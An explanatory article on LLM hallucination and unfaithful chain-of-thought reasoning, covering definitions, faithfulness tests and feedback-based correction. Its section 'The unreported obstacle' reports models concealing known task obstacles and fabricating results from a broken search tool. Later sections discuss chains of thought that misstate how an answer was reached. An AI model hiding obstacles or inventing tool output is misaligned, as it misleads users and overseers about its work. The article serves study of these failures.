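# Hallucination and unfaithful reasoning in large language models, and the case for correcting them with feedback

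## What is a language model's raw output, and what does correcting it with feedback mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using the text so far to calculate what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is wrong. Researchers single out two kinds of failure. A model hallucinates when it presents plausible but false or unsupported content as fact or as drawn from a source. Its reasoning is unfaithful when the steps it writes out either do not lead to its answer or do not report how the model reached it. Researchers usually propose correcting both with feedback, meaning any signal about the quality of an output that people or programs use to change the output or the model.

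### Predicting the next token

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

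The upright bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that actually came next in the training text get a higher probability. *RLP* (2025) traces the idea of predicting what comes next in a text to work by Claude Shannon in 1951.

A procedure called decoding turns the model's list of probabilities into text by picking a token, adding it to the end and running the model again. Suppose a model has so far produced "Emmy Noether, German mathematician, born in Erlangen in". Treat a year as a single token, and assume there are only three candidates: 1882, the correct year, with probability 0.6, 1884 with 0.3 and 1880 with 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it outputs 1882. Pure sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it outputs a wrong year 40% of the time.

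Most systems use something in between. Temperature sampling gives each token a probability proportional to exp(u/t), where u is the token's score and t is the temperature. At t = 1 the probabilities don't change. At t = 0.5 they are squared and rescaled, which raises 1882 to about 0.78. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so k = 2 removes 1880 and gives 1884 a one in three chance. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, so p = 0.5 keeps only 1882. Users can't always control these settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores all three, according to OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models.

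This procedure does not look up facts at any step. If the model had given 1884 the highest probability, greedy decoding would print the wrong year every time, and the sentence would be just as well formed.

### Base models and post-training

A model with only this training is a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, states, "A base model does not answer you". If a user asks for a short biography of Emmy Noether, the model may well output a second essay question, since instructions on web pages often come in lists. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) has a side-by-side demonstration with a small Mistral model, whose base version just continues the text of the instruction.

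Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their procedure at OpenAI set the pattern for what the field now calls post-training. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language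 model's weights to raise the scores. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers have since added a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an ordinary program scores the model's output by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests.

Large companies publish little about their training pipelines, so the best view of a complete one comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), for which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data and intermediate models from every stage. They trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then on long documents. They used this base model to make a Think model, which writes out reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct model, which answers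 directly. Base training took about 47 days for the larger Think model, and post-training took about nine. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller Think model needed about 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

The two phases overlap somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and samples of written-out reasoning in the 100 billion tokens of the middle stage. The result still counts as a base model because the objective is next-token prediction, but it has already trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text.

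A language model's "raw output" is the first text it produces, before anything has checked or revised it. A chatbot's raw output already reflects feedback because, unlike a base model, the chatbot has been trained on judgements of earlier outputs. Comparing "raw" with "corrected" text from a commercial model therefore shows the effect of adding more feedback to a model already shaped by it.

### Chains of thought

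The text a model writes before its answer can also affect the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, reasoning steps and an answer. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only questions and answers, but when they included reasoning steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The researchers called this intermediate text a chain of thought. Earlier, similar techniques included the "scratchpad" cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and other researchers soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt could produce a chain without any examples.

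Unlike an ordinary explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model calculates the probabilities of the answer's tokens conditioned on the chain. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this as sampling steps r₁ … r_K and an answer a together from p(r₁ … r_K, a | x), where x is the question. The model generates the steps by the same next-token process as the rest of its output, so they can contain the same errors, and the formula does not require the answer to follow logically from them. Wei and colleagues wrote that the chain suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but they left open what the model had actually computed.

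A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates both orders, answering before explaining and reasoning before answering. The riddle is about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then defends that answer line by line, while acknowledging that sugar is white. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly settling on the coffee bean. But in one muddled sentence of its reasoning, it claims that the pencil and the candle fit well and gives a reason that counts against them.

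Developers can now train models to produce such chains of reasoning instead of depending on prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one method. Starting from a base model, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for following the format. Training then used each attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean) / sd, where r is its reward, and mean and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

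DeepSeek's team placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. They used an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, rather than a process reward, which scores the individual steps. A chain of reasoning with a bad step therefore gets the same reward as a sound one if it still reaches the right answer.

As training went on, the chains grew longer and more often contained the word "wait", followed by a recheck of an earlier step. So the raw output itself now includes some checking and revising. The amount can vary, because current Claude models produce more reasoning for more complex requests, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking* documentation.

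### The scheme of Pan and colleagues

By the summer of 2023 there were dozens of methods for improving a model's output with feedback. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey first posted that August, describes them in a single framework, using an analogy with medicine. The language model is the patient, and it turns an input x into an output y. A critic, the doctor, takes x and y and returns feedback c. A refine model, the treatment, takes x, y and c and returns a new output. Some refine models change the language model's weights instead of the text. The same program can serve as language model, critic and refine model.

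They then classify methods by what gets corrected, where the feedback comes from, what form it takes, when it is used and how the repair works.

Pan and colleagues name four targets for correction: hallucination, unfaithful reasoning, toxic or otherwise harmful content, and flawed code. They define unfaithful reasoning as a conclusion that does not follow from the chain of reasoning before it. Their definition excludes reasoning that reads well but does not accurately describe what produced the answer.

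The survey proposes feedback as a common remedy for these flaws by analogy with people, who learn from their mistakes when others point them out. The analogy makes the remedy plausible but doesn't show that it works. To correct a given flaw, a critic has to detect it, and the refiner has to act on the comment without spoiling what was already right. A compiler or a test run can expose many faults in code with little effort. Detecting a false date requires a reliable reference work. Reasoning is harder to check, and Pan and colleagues concede that most reasoning tasks lack good references to compare an output against.

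The main distinction among sources of feedback is between people and machines. Human feedback is a person's assessment of a model's output, in the form of a rating, a ranking, or a written comment. It is expensive, and nobody can supply it while a user waits for a reply. Automated feedback requires no human assessment. It may come from the model itself, when prompted for a critique, or from an external source: another trained model, a tool such as a code interpreter, a body of knowledge such as Wikipedia, or an evaluation metric.

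RLHF is hard to classify as either human or automated feedback. People supply the rankings, but the score used to update the model's weights comes from a reward model trained to imitate those rankings. Pan and colleagues discuss RLHF under human feedback, but their table of methods lists its source as a reward model. The distinction matters in practice because, as *What Broke & Why* warns, a learned judge can be "flattered, padded, and fooled".

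Pan and colleagues use "self-correction" for nearly any repair with automated feedback, including feedback from search engines. In the narrower sense, self-correction means that a model revises its own answer without outside information. This narrower definition separates the claim that a model can correct itself alone from the claim that it can do so with outside help.

Feedback can be a number or text. A number is easy to use for training or for ranking candidate outputs, but it gives little information about what is wrong. Text can identify the error and suggest a fix. For example, one system in the survey produces editing notes such as "remove unsourced claim".

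The method of correction depends on when it happens. Correction during training changes the model's weights, so it requires access to them, which outsiders do not have for closed models. It also requires feedback in a form that an algorithm can optimise, and it is slow to take effect. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this delay "correction lag", the time between a piece of feedback and the point at which the system consistently gives the corrected output.

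Correction during generation does not change the model's weights. In generate-then-rank, the model produces many candidate outputs and a critic picks the best. Pan and colleagues classify this as correction during generation, although every candidate is complete before the critic evaluates it. In feedback-guided decoding, the critic scores each reasoning step as it appears, and a search procedure extends the promising steps and drops the rest.

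Post-hoc correction starts once the model has generated the whole text. The same model may criticise and rewrite its draft over several rounds, an outside tool may supply the criticism, or several copies of a model may exchange answers and revise them, a method known as debate. Post-hoc correction suits tasks such as summarising, where a critic can hardly judge an unfinished summary. *FactCorrector* (2026) still uses the three-way division by timing to classify its own post-hoc method for correcting factual errors.

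### A wrong date, flagged and revised

Suppose the model in the Noether example samples the wrong year and the biography reads "born in Erlangen in 1884". A critic with a search tool turns the sentence into a question about Noether's date of birth, retrieves an encyclopedia entry and compares it with the draft. If the critic returned only a 0, for "bad", the refiner could not tell whether the year, the town or the profession was wrong. The critic could instead return a sentence saying that the draft has 1884 and the entry has 23 March 1882. Given the request, the draft and that comment, the refiner rewrites the line with 1882. In the scheme's terms, the target is a hallucination, the source is external knowledge, the form is words and the timing is post hoc.

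Feedback could also be used to address the same mistake at other stages. A system could generate ten biographies and keep one whose date agrees with the entry. Or raters could mark down false dates in thousands of training examples, which might make such errors rarer for all users once the developer releases the retrained model. The post-hoc repair helps the reader immediately but doesn't change the model's weights, so the next biography of Noether it generates is just as likely to contain the incorrect date of 1884.

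When the model writes a chain of thought, it might state that Noether died in 1935 aged 53, so she was born in 1882, but still answer 1884. A critic can find this break in inference by comparing the chain with the answer, without looking anything up. The model might instead write that Noether died in 1935 aged 51, so she was born in 1884. The subtraction is correct and the answer follows, but the age is false, and a critic that checks only the logic will miss the error.

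## What counts as a hallucination?

The false year in the Noether biography, 1884, is a hallucination under most current definitions because it is plausible and wrong. The researchers who introduced the word to the study of machine-written summaries instead checked the text against a source document and treated its factual accuracy as a separate question.

### From summaries to chatbots

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it approvingly for programs that add plausible detail to blurred pictures of faces, but in language research it came to mean a fault. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, argues that the term fits because hallucinated text seems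 to rest on a real source, much as a hallucination feels like a real perception. The survey's standard definition is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

That definition suits summarising, because a summary always has a source. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google asked people to check machine-written one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the summary garbled information from the article, and extrinsic if it added information that the article did not support. Ji and colleagues drew the distinction more sharply, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source.

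More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination could still be true, if the program had added correct background, but over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Checking these summaries against the article was therefore a fairly good way to catch falsehoods too.

A chatbot often has no source text to be faithful to. If a user asks when Noether was born, the answer can only be usefully checked against the facts, so researchers extended the older vocabulary to cover such cases. In a survey first posted in 2023, Lei Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into two types. A factuality hallucination contradicts known facts or invents something that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context, or the model's own reasoning. By this definition, a model that derives 1882 in its chain of thought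 and then answers 1884 has hallucinated, whereas Pan and colleagues treat this as a separate fault.

HalluLens, a benchmark that Yejin Bang and colleagues released in 2025, keeps "intrinsic" for content that conflicts with the user's input but redefines "extrinsic" as content inconsistent with the model's training data. Its designers wanted to separate hallucination from factuality, so a model that accurately reproduces a mistake in its training data has a factuality problem but has not hallucinated. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, which makes this definition hard to apply. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports another usage, in which intrinsic factors are causes of hallucination within the model and extrinsic factors are causes in the knowledge it draws on. Readers therefore can't be sure what a paper means by "extrinsic hallucinations" unless it defines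 the term.

Other researchers narrowed the term. Writing in *Nature* in 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford singled out confabulations, which they defined as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. They excluded errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model might correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add to this description that the model answers even though it lacks the knowledge to support an answer. This is a likely cause of the instability, but an outsider can observe only the instability itself.

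OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and also describes them as cases where a model confidently gives an untrue answer. A wrong answer like "Possibly 1884, but I'm not sure" fits the first definition but not the second, because the model expresses little confidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes confidence part of the definition, so admitting ignorance cannot be a hallucination. Only 35% of the recent papers it surveyed define the term as confident incorrectness. This loose usage causes practical problems. When the study re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two models, most gave higher hallucination scores to "I don't know" than to confident errors.

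### Six outputs under five schemes

Suppose a model produces the six outputs below. The first two summarize an article about Noether that the user supplied, and the rest answer questions without a source. The wrong birthdays come from a real case, in which OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of its researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got a different false date each time.

| Output | Maynez, Ji | Huang | HalluLens | Farquhar's confabulation | OpenAI: plausible but false |
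|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article has 1882, the summary has 1884 | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic | Only if the year changes between samples | Yes |
| The summary adds, correctly, that Noether came from Erlangen; the article names no town | Extrinsic | Unclear | No, if the training data has the town | No | No |
| Three different wrong birthdays for Kalai | No source to compare | Factuality | Extrinsic | Yes | Yes |
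| "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon", on every run | No source to compare | Factuality | No, if the training data repeats the myth | No | Yes |
| In 2026, a model trained on text up to early 2022 names Elizabeth II as the reigning British monarch | No source to compare | Factuality | No | No, if stable | Yes |
| "There is one letter n in Erlangen" | No source to compare | Factuality | Unclear | Only if the count changes | Yes |

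The true addition about Erlangen is a hallucination only under the oldest scheme. Whether it is a problem depends on the task. A biographer might welcome it, but a lawyer who wants a summary of one witness's statement needs the summary to include only what the witness said.

The schemes split differently over the answers about the Great Wall and the late queen. Both answers are false, but both may match the training data perfectly. Outdated knowledge is therefore a hallucination if the standard is the world at the time of the question, but not if the standard is the training text. The training-text standard suits someone measuring how well a model retains what it read, but not a user who has to rely on the answer. Farquhar and colleagues' category also excludes both answers, and any detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers will not flag them.

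*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) turns this observation into a general rule. Anyone who calls an output a hallucination should first specify a reference world, the inputs visible to the model, and a conflict policy for deciding which source takes precedence when two disagree. If the supplied article misprints Noether's birth year as 1884 and the summary gives 1882 without comment, the summary is unfaithful if the article takes precedence and correct if real-world facts do. For an agent working in a web browser, the reference world is the actual page, and the agent hallucinates if, for example, it reports a button that isn't there. The definition makes other schemes easier to compare, since most of them differ in their choice of reference world, but it leaves that choice to whoever applies it.

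### Can anyone define it precisely?

Kees van Deemter, a computational linguist at Utrecht, argued in 2024 that researchers were still unclear about what they were counting. Van Deemter examined the existing classifications for programs that turn data into text and proposed to redefine their categories in terms of logical consequence. Roughly, a text contains a hallucination when it states something that does not follow from the input, and an omission when the input contains something that does not follow from the text. A single text can contain both. Such repairs seemed necessary because the older categories overlap as worded. A claim that contradicts the source ("intrinsic") also cannot be verified from it ("extrinsic"), so the second category, read literally, includes the first.

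Van Deemter did not think logic removed every difficulty, and saw limitations in all current thinking on the subject. Ordinary prose raises many of these difficulties. If the input says that Noether died at 53, it is unclear whether "died young" follows, or how much background knowledge a reader may use to decide. A chatbot answering from its weights also has no input to serve as the data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, take a route around such "definitional tangles". They start from a finite set X of plausible texts and assume that somebody has divided it into errors E and valid texts V, with no overlap. The error rate of a model is then the probability that a text sampled from it lands in E:

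err = p̂(E)

Here p̂ is the probability distribution the model has learned. For hallucinations, E contains the plausible texts with at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" belongs to V. Kalai and colleagues point out that learning theory already works this way, since researchers can analyse programs that tell dogs from cats without deciding how to classify a photograph that contains both.

This is a reasonable answer for proving theorems, because a result that holds for every division of X also holds for whichever one van Deemter's critics and defenders eventually agree on. But it doesn't help someone who has to grade actual biographies. The division is also coarse. A biography with one wrong date goes into E, along with biographies that are entirely false. A lucky guess at a birthday goes into V with the well-supported answers.

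The term "hallucination" can also be broad enough to cover mistakes that most readers would call bad grammar. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of language model that uses only the previous two words, so it cannot determine whether "completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". They count the resulting mistakes as hallucinations.

### Error, lying and bullshit

These definitions all compare the text with something else, but the everyday words for false speech also depend on what the speaker believes. An honest mistake is a falsehood that the speaker believes, and a lie, on the usual account, is something the speaker believes to be false and says in order to deceive. To apply either term to a language model, researchers need a substitute for belief, such as whether the correct information was in the model's input or whether the model gives the correct answer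 when asked in another way. The chatbot that produced three birthdays does not count as lying by these tests, since nothing suggests that it had the right date available.

It doesn't look much like an honest mistake either, because a person who is sincerely wrong about a birthday usually sticks to one date. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at Glasgow, proposed in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of it in order to steer people away from it. Hicks and colleagues object that "hallucination" suggests a misperception, when the model doesn't perceive anything. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves misleading the audience about the speaker's aims, and they hold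 that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

On this view, 1882 and 1884 are equally bullshit, because the same next-token process produces both true and false answers. The word is therefore of little use for separating true outputs from false ones, though it may describe a base model well.

It is harder to call a model indifferent to the truth after post-training. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5 a set of 4,326 factual questions and scored it by right answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions. It scored 0.05 when given only the questions, and 0.18 when also told that declining to answer would earn half credit. Declining at random would have moved the score towards zero, so the model must have withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. Something in its processing tracks whether it is likely to be correct, even if that falls well short of caring about the truth.

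### The unreported obstacle

Cases where a model has the correct information but leaves it out are harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published on 17 November with the company's newest models, includes a test called Blocker Deception, which measures whether a model discloses an obstacle to its task, such as a missing file. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra concealed the obstacle in 11.09% of cases, GPT-6.2 Astra in 22.28%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 24.08%. These percentages cover only cases with an obstacle, so they don't show how often the models' reports hide something overall.

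Suppose a user asks for a timeline of Noether's life from three files, one of which is missing. The model builds a timeline from the other two and reports, "I have compiled the timeline and put the entries in order." This statement is true, so it doesn't fit the definition "plausible but false" unless one counts the false impression that the timeline is complete. Compared with the record of the work, the report is an omission in van Deemter's sense. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* reserves the term for errors that reflect incorrect beliefs about the reference world, and the model had already found that a file was missing, so its report may not qualify.

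That last point brings the case close to deception. The card's own summary, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" establishes that the information was available, but not that the models left it out on purpose. According to 极客公园, Dan Shipper, founder of the media company Every, complained that GPT-6.2 Astra pushes brevity so far that its writing becomes obscure. A model trained to be terse might omit an obstacle along with much else, and the rates alone cannot distinguish that from concealment, though the user misses the same information in both cases.

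A related test gives the model a search tool that does not work. 极客公园 reports that the fabrication rate on this test rose from 7.58% to 23.00% for models called through OpenAI's API. Invented search results are plausible and false, so they are hallucinations by OpenAI's definition. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the broken search tool in the chapter after the one on hallucinations, which is about alignment, under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) lists Blocker Deception directly after the same heading. Anyone who takes a model's hallucination rate from the hallucinations chapter will miss both the broken search tool and Blocker Deception.

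## What counts as unfaithful reasoning?

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misleads the reader about how the model got its answer, much as a report can mislead the user about a task by not mentioning that a file was missing. Researchers also call a chain unfaithful when part of it doesn't follow from what came before, and a chain can have either fault without the other.

### The two meanings as conditions

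Pan and colleagues mean a break in inference. Write x for the question, c for the chain and a for the answer. Their condition for faithful reasoning then concerns only the text:

x, c ⊨ a

Reasoning can be called faithful when its steps entail (⊨) its conclusion, which a reader can check without access to the model. *Logic-LM* (2023) uses the word this way. Its language model translates a problem into a formal language and a solver does the rest, so the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. In *FACT-E* (2026), "intra-chain faithfulness" covers the logical links between steps and also requires the steps themselves to be correct.

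*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness differently: an interpretation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper was about explanations of language software in general, and it appeared two years before Wei and colleagues described chains of thought. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this definition to chains of thought, as did Tamera Lanham and colleagues in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, and most later work follows them. Under this definition, an unfaithful chain gives a false account of what produced the answer.

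This condition is harder to write down, because nobody has a full record of a model's reasoning process to compare the chain with. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, get at it through behaviour instead. In slightly different notation, let x′ be an altered version of the question, a(x′) the answer the model gives to it, and c(x′) the answer that the reasons in the original chain imply for it. The account is true if

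a(x′) = c(x′) for every relevant x′

If a chain derives a triangle's perimeter from its sides, changing the side lengths should change the answer as the derivation implies, and changing the pupil's name in the problem should not affect it. Pres and colleagues alter the factors that the chain presents as decisive, which reveals stated reasons that had no effect on the answer. To find an influence that the chain omits, a tester has to alter something it does not mention. In both cases, a single altered input x′ refutes the chain's account if the answer does not respond as the account implies, whereas proving the account could mean checking almost every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point about comparing a system's explanations across similar inputs.

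Some researchers require only that the answer depend on the chain. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asks a model for its answer with and without written reasoning, and counts the chain as faithful if the two answers differ. Mehta concedes that such a chain can still contain logical errors. The test can also give odd results, because it counts a correct derivation as unfaithful if the model gives the same right answer without it, and counts a chain as faithful if it leads the model from the right answer to a wrong one.

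*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates claims about how the whole chain relates the question to the answer from claims about single steps. A chain may be necessary for the answer and still contain several steps that don't affect the answer.

### Eight chains

The triangle problem below, including its planted false sum, comes from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The second question asks whether Emmy Noether was born in (A) Göttingen or (B) Erlangen, the correct answer, and the prompt includes a professor's opinion as a hint. Reasoning is "sound" if its steps are true and the answer follows from them, and "faithful" if it is a true account of how the model reached its answer.

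| | Perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm | Noether's birthplace, with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and faithful | "The hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30." The answer comes from these steps. | The hint is A. "The professor favours A, but Noether was born in Erlangen, so B." The model answers B with or without the hint. |
| Sound but unfaithful | The same words. The model has memorised 30 for this triangle and would give it whatever the steps contained. | The hint is B. "Noether was born in Erlangen, so B." Without the hint, the model answers A. |
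| Wrong but faithful | "The hypotenuse is 5 + 12 = 17, and 5 + 12 + 17 = 34." The model makes the same mistake with other legs. | The hint is A. "I would have picked B, but a professor must be right, so A." Without the hint, the model answers B. |
| Wrong and unfaithful | The prompt contains "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". "The hypotenuse is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 32." Without that line, the model answers 30. | The hint is A. "Noether was born in Göttingen, so A." Without the hint, the model answers B. |

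The two sound chains of reasoning about the triangle are identical, so a reader can't tell from the text which one is faithful. Even a mathematician who confirmed every line would not know whether the model had used any of them to reach its answer.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out grading explanations against human-provided correct answers, which would penalise the chain with the hypotenuse of 17 even though it shows exactly where the model goes wrong. To show the danger of mistaking plausibility for faithfulness, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive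 explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge could trust it without good reason.

Soundness is also a separate matter, though Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about it. They list it among four "jointly necessary" conditions for a faithful chain, but they also write that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The second statement fits their own summary better. They say a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, and an accurate report of bad reasoning does both.

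Few of these chains would violate Pan and colleagues' condition. The answer 34 follows from a hypotenuse of 17, and A follows from the claim that Noether was born in Göttingen. The 32 is debatable, since one can treat a bad sum as either a false statement or a bad inference. Another case from Barez and colleagues clearly violates the condition. A model calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and answers 30. The answer is right, but it does not follow from the calculation. The account is also false, because the 13 came from something the model never wrote down.

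### A hallucinated step is a different fault

The last chain about Noether falsely states that she was born in Göttingen. This is a hallucination, and checking an encyclopedia would reveal it. The chain also omits the professor's opinion, which decided the answer. An encyclopedia would not reveal that omission, so finding the two faults requires different evidence.

Either fault can occur without the other. A critic with a search tool would find no errors in the chain about Noether, which is sound but unfaithful. A critic that checked only whether a chain describes how the model reached its answer would find no fault in the one with the hypotenuse of 17.

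Unfaithful reasoning can also be a hallucination when the model makes an explicit claim about itself. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That account is false, and it is also a hallucination if the reference world is the model's own processing. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used is different, because it misleads by omission and makes no false statement about the model.

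### Must a chain contain every influence?

One strict standard allows no gaps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the question to influence the answer only by way of the chain:

x → c → a

For reasoning to be faithful, the chain has to carry the information relevant to the answer and play a causal role in producing it, and there must be no shortcut from the input x to the answer a.

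In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist had criticized the core of this idea, the requirement that the answer be a function of the chain alone, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. A chain can be a true account without meeting this requirement, because earlier reasoning inside the model could produce both the answer and a chain that accurately transcribes that reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect on an easy question. Meeting the requirement also doesn't guarantee a true account, because the visible text might argue for A on one ground while carrying a hidden message that supports A on another, and the answer would still depend only on the chain.

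The essay also has a thought experiment about tests that tamper with chains of thought. An experimenter asks someone which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of their voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The person regains control just before the last word, which is the answer. Answering "French" would contradict the words already spoken and so be unfaithful by the experimenter's standard, but answering "Italian" would be false. This is a good objection to treating dependence on the chain as a virtue in itself. It is weaker against tests that plant hints, because the model writes its own chain in those tests.

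Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be an idealised model of the computation, provided it includes the critical causes. Besides soundness, they require causal relevance, causal dependence of the answer on the reasoning, and completeness about the decisive factors. A step is causally irrelevant if replacing it with its negation does not change the answer.

Barez and colleagues had argued in the first version of the paper, in July 2025, that chains are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They reasoned that a model can follow several routes to an answer at once, while a chain is a single line of text that can capture at most one of them. To find √144, for example, a model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run a procedure for square roots and match the problem to similar ones in its training data. The model tends to produce a chain that sounds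 reasonable, which is misleading if another route mattered more.

They concede that the evidence for parallel routes comes mainly from smaller models. Their treatment of redundancy is also problematic, because they count a step as causally irrelevant if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. Someone asked for the square root of 144 who remembers that 12 × 12 = 144 and also works out the root has two reasons for answering 12, and each is a real reason even though the other would have been enough. A step that can be deleted without changing the answer may therefore still be part of a true but partial account of the reasoning.

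They worry most about how people use chains. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain reflects the model's actual computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. They still recommend chains for communication and monitoring, but want anyone who presents one as an explanation to test it first.

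The most direct reply comes from Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that leaving out a hint may make a chain incomplete without making it unfaithful, since any short text about a distributed computation has to compress it. They also point out that a hint can work through a chain that never names it. Suppose that the hint "A" leads a model to dwell on Noether's years at Göttingen, and that this text then pushes it towards A. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the chain the model writes in response, while x and c are the originals. Two differences separate the routes:

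direct effect = p(A | x_h, c) − p(A | x, c)

indirect effect = p(A | x, c_h) − p(A | x, c)

Suppose the probability of A is 0.1 with neither change, 0.3 with only the hint and 0.6 with only the new chain. The hint's direct effect is then 0.2, and its indirect effect, through the chain, is 0.5, so the chain influences the answer rather than just justifying it afterward. These numbers are made up, but Zaman and Srivastava did find indirect effects in several models.

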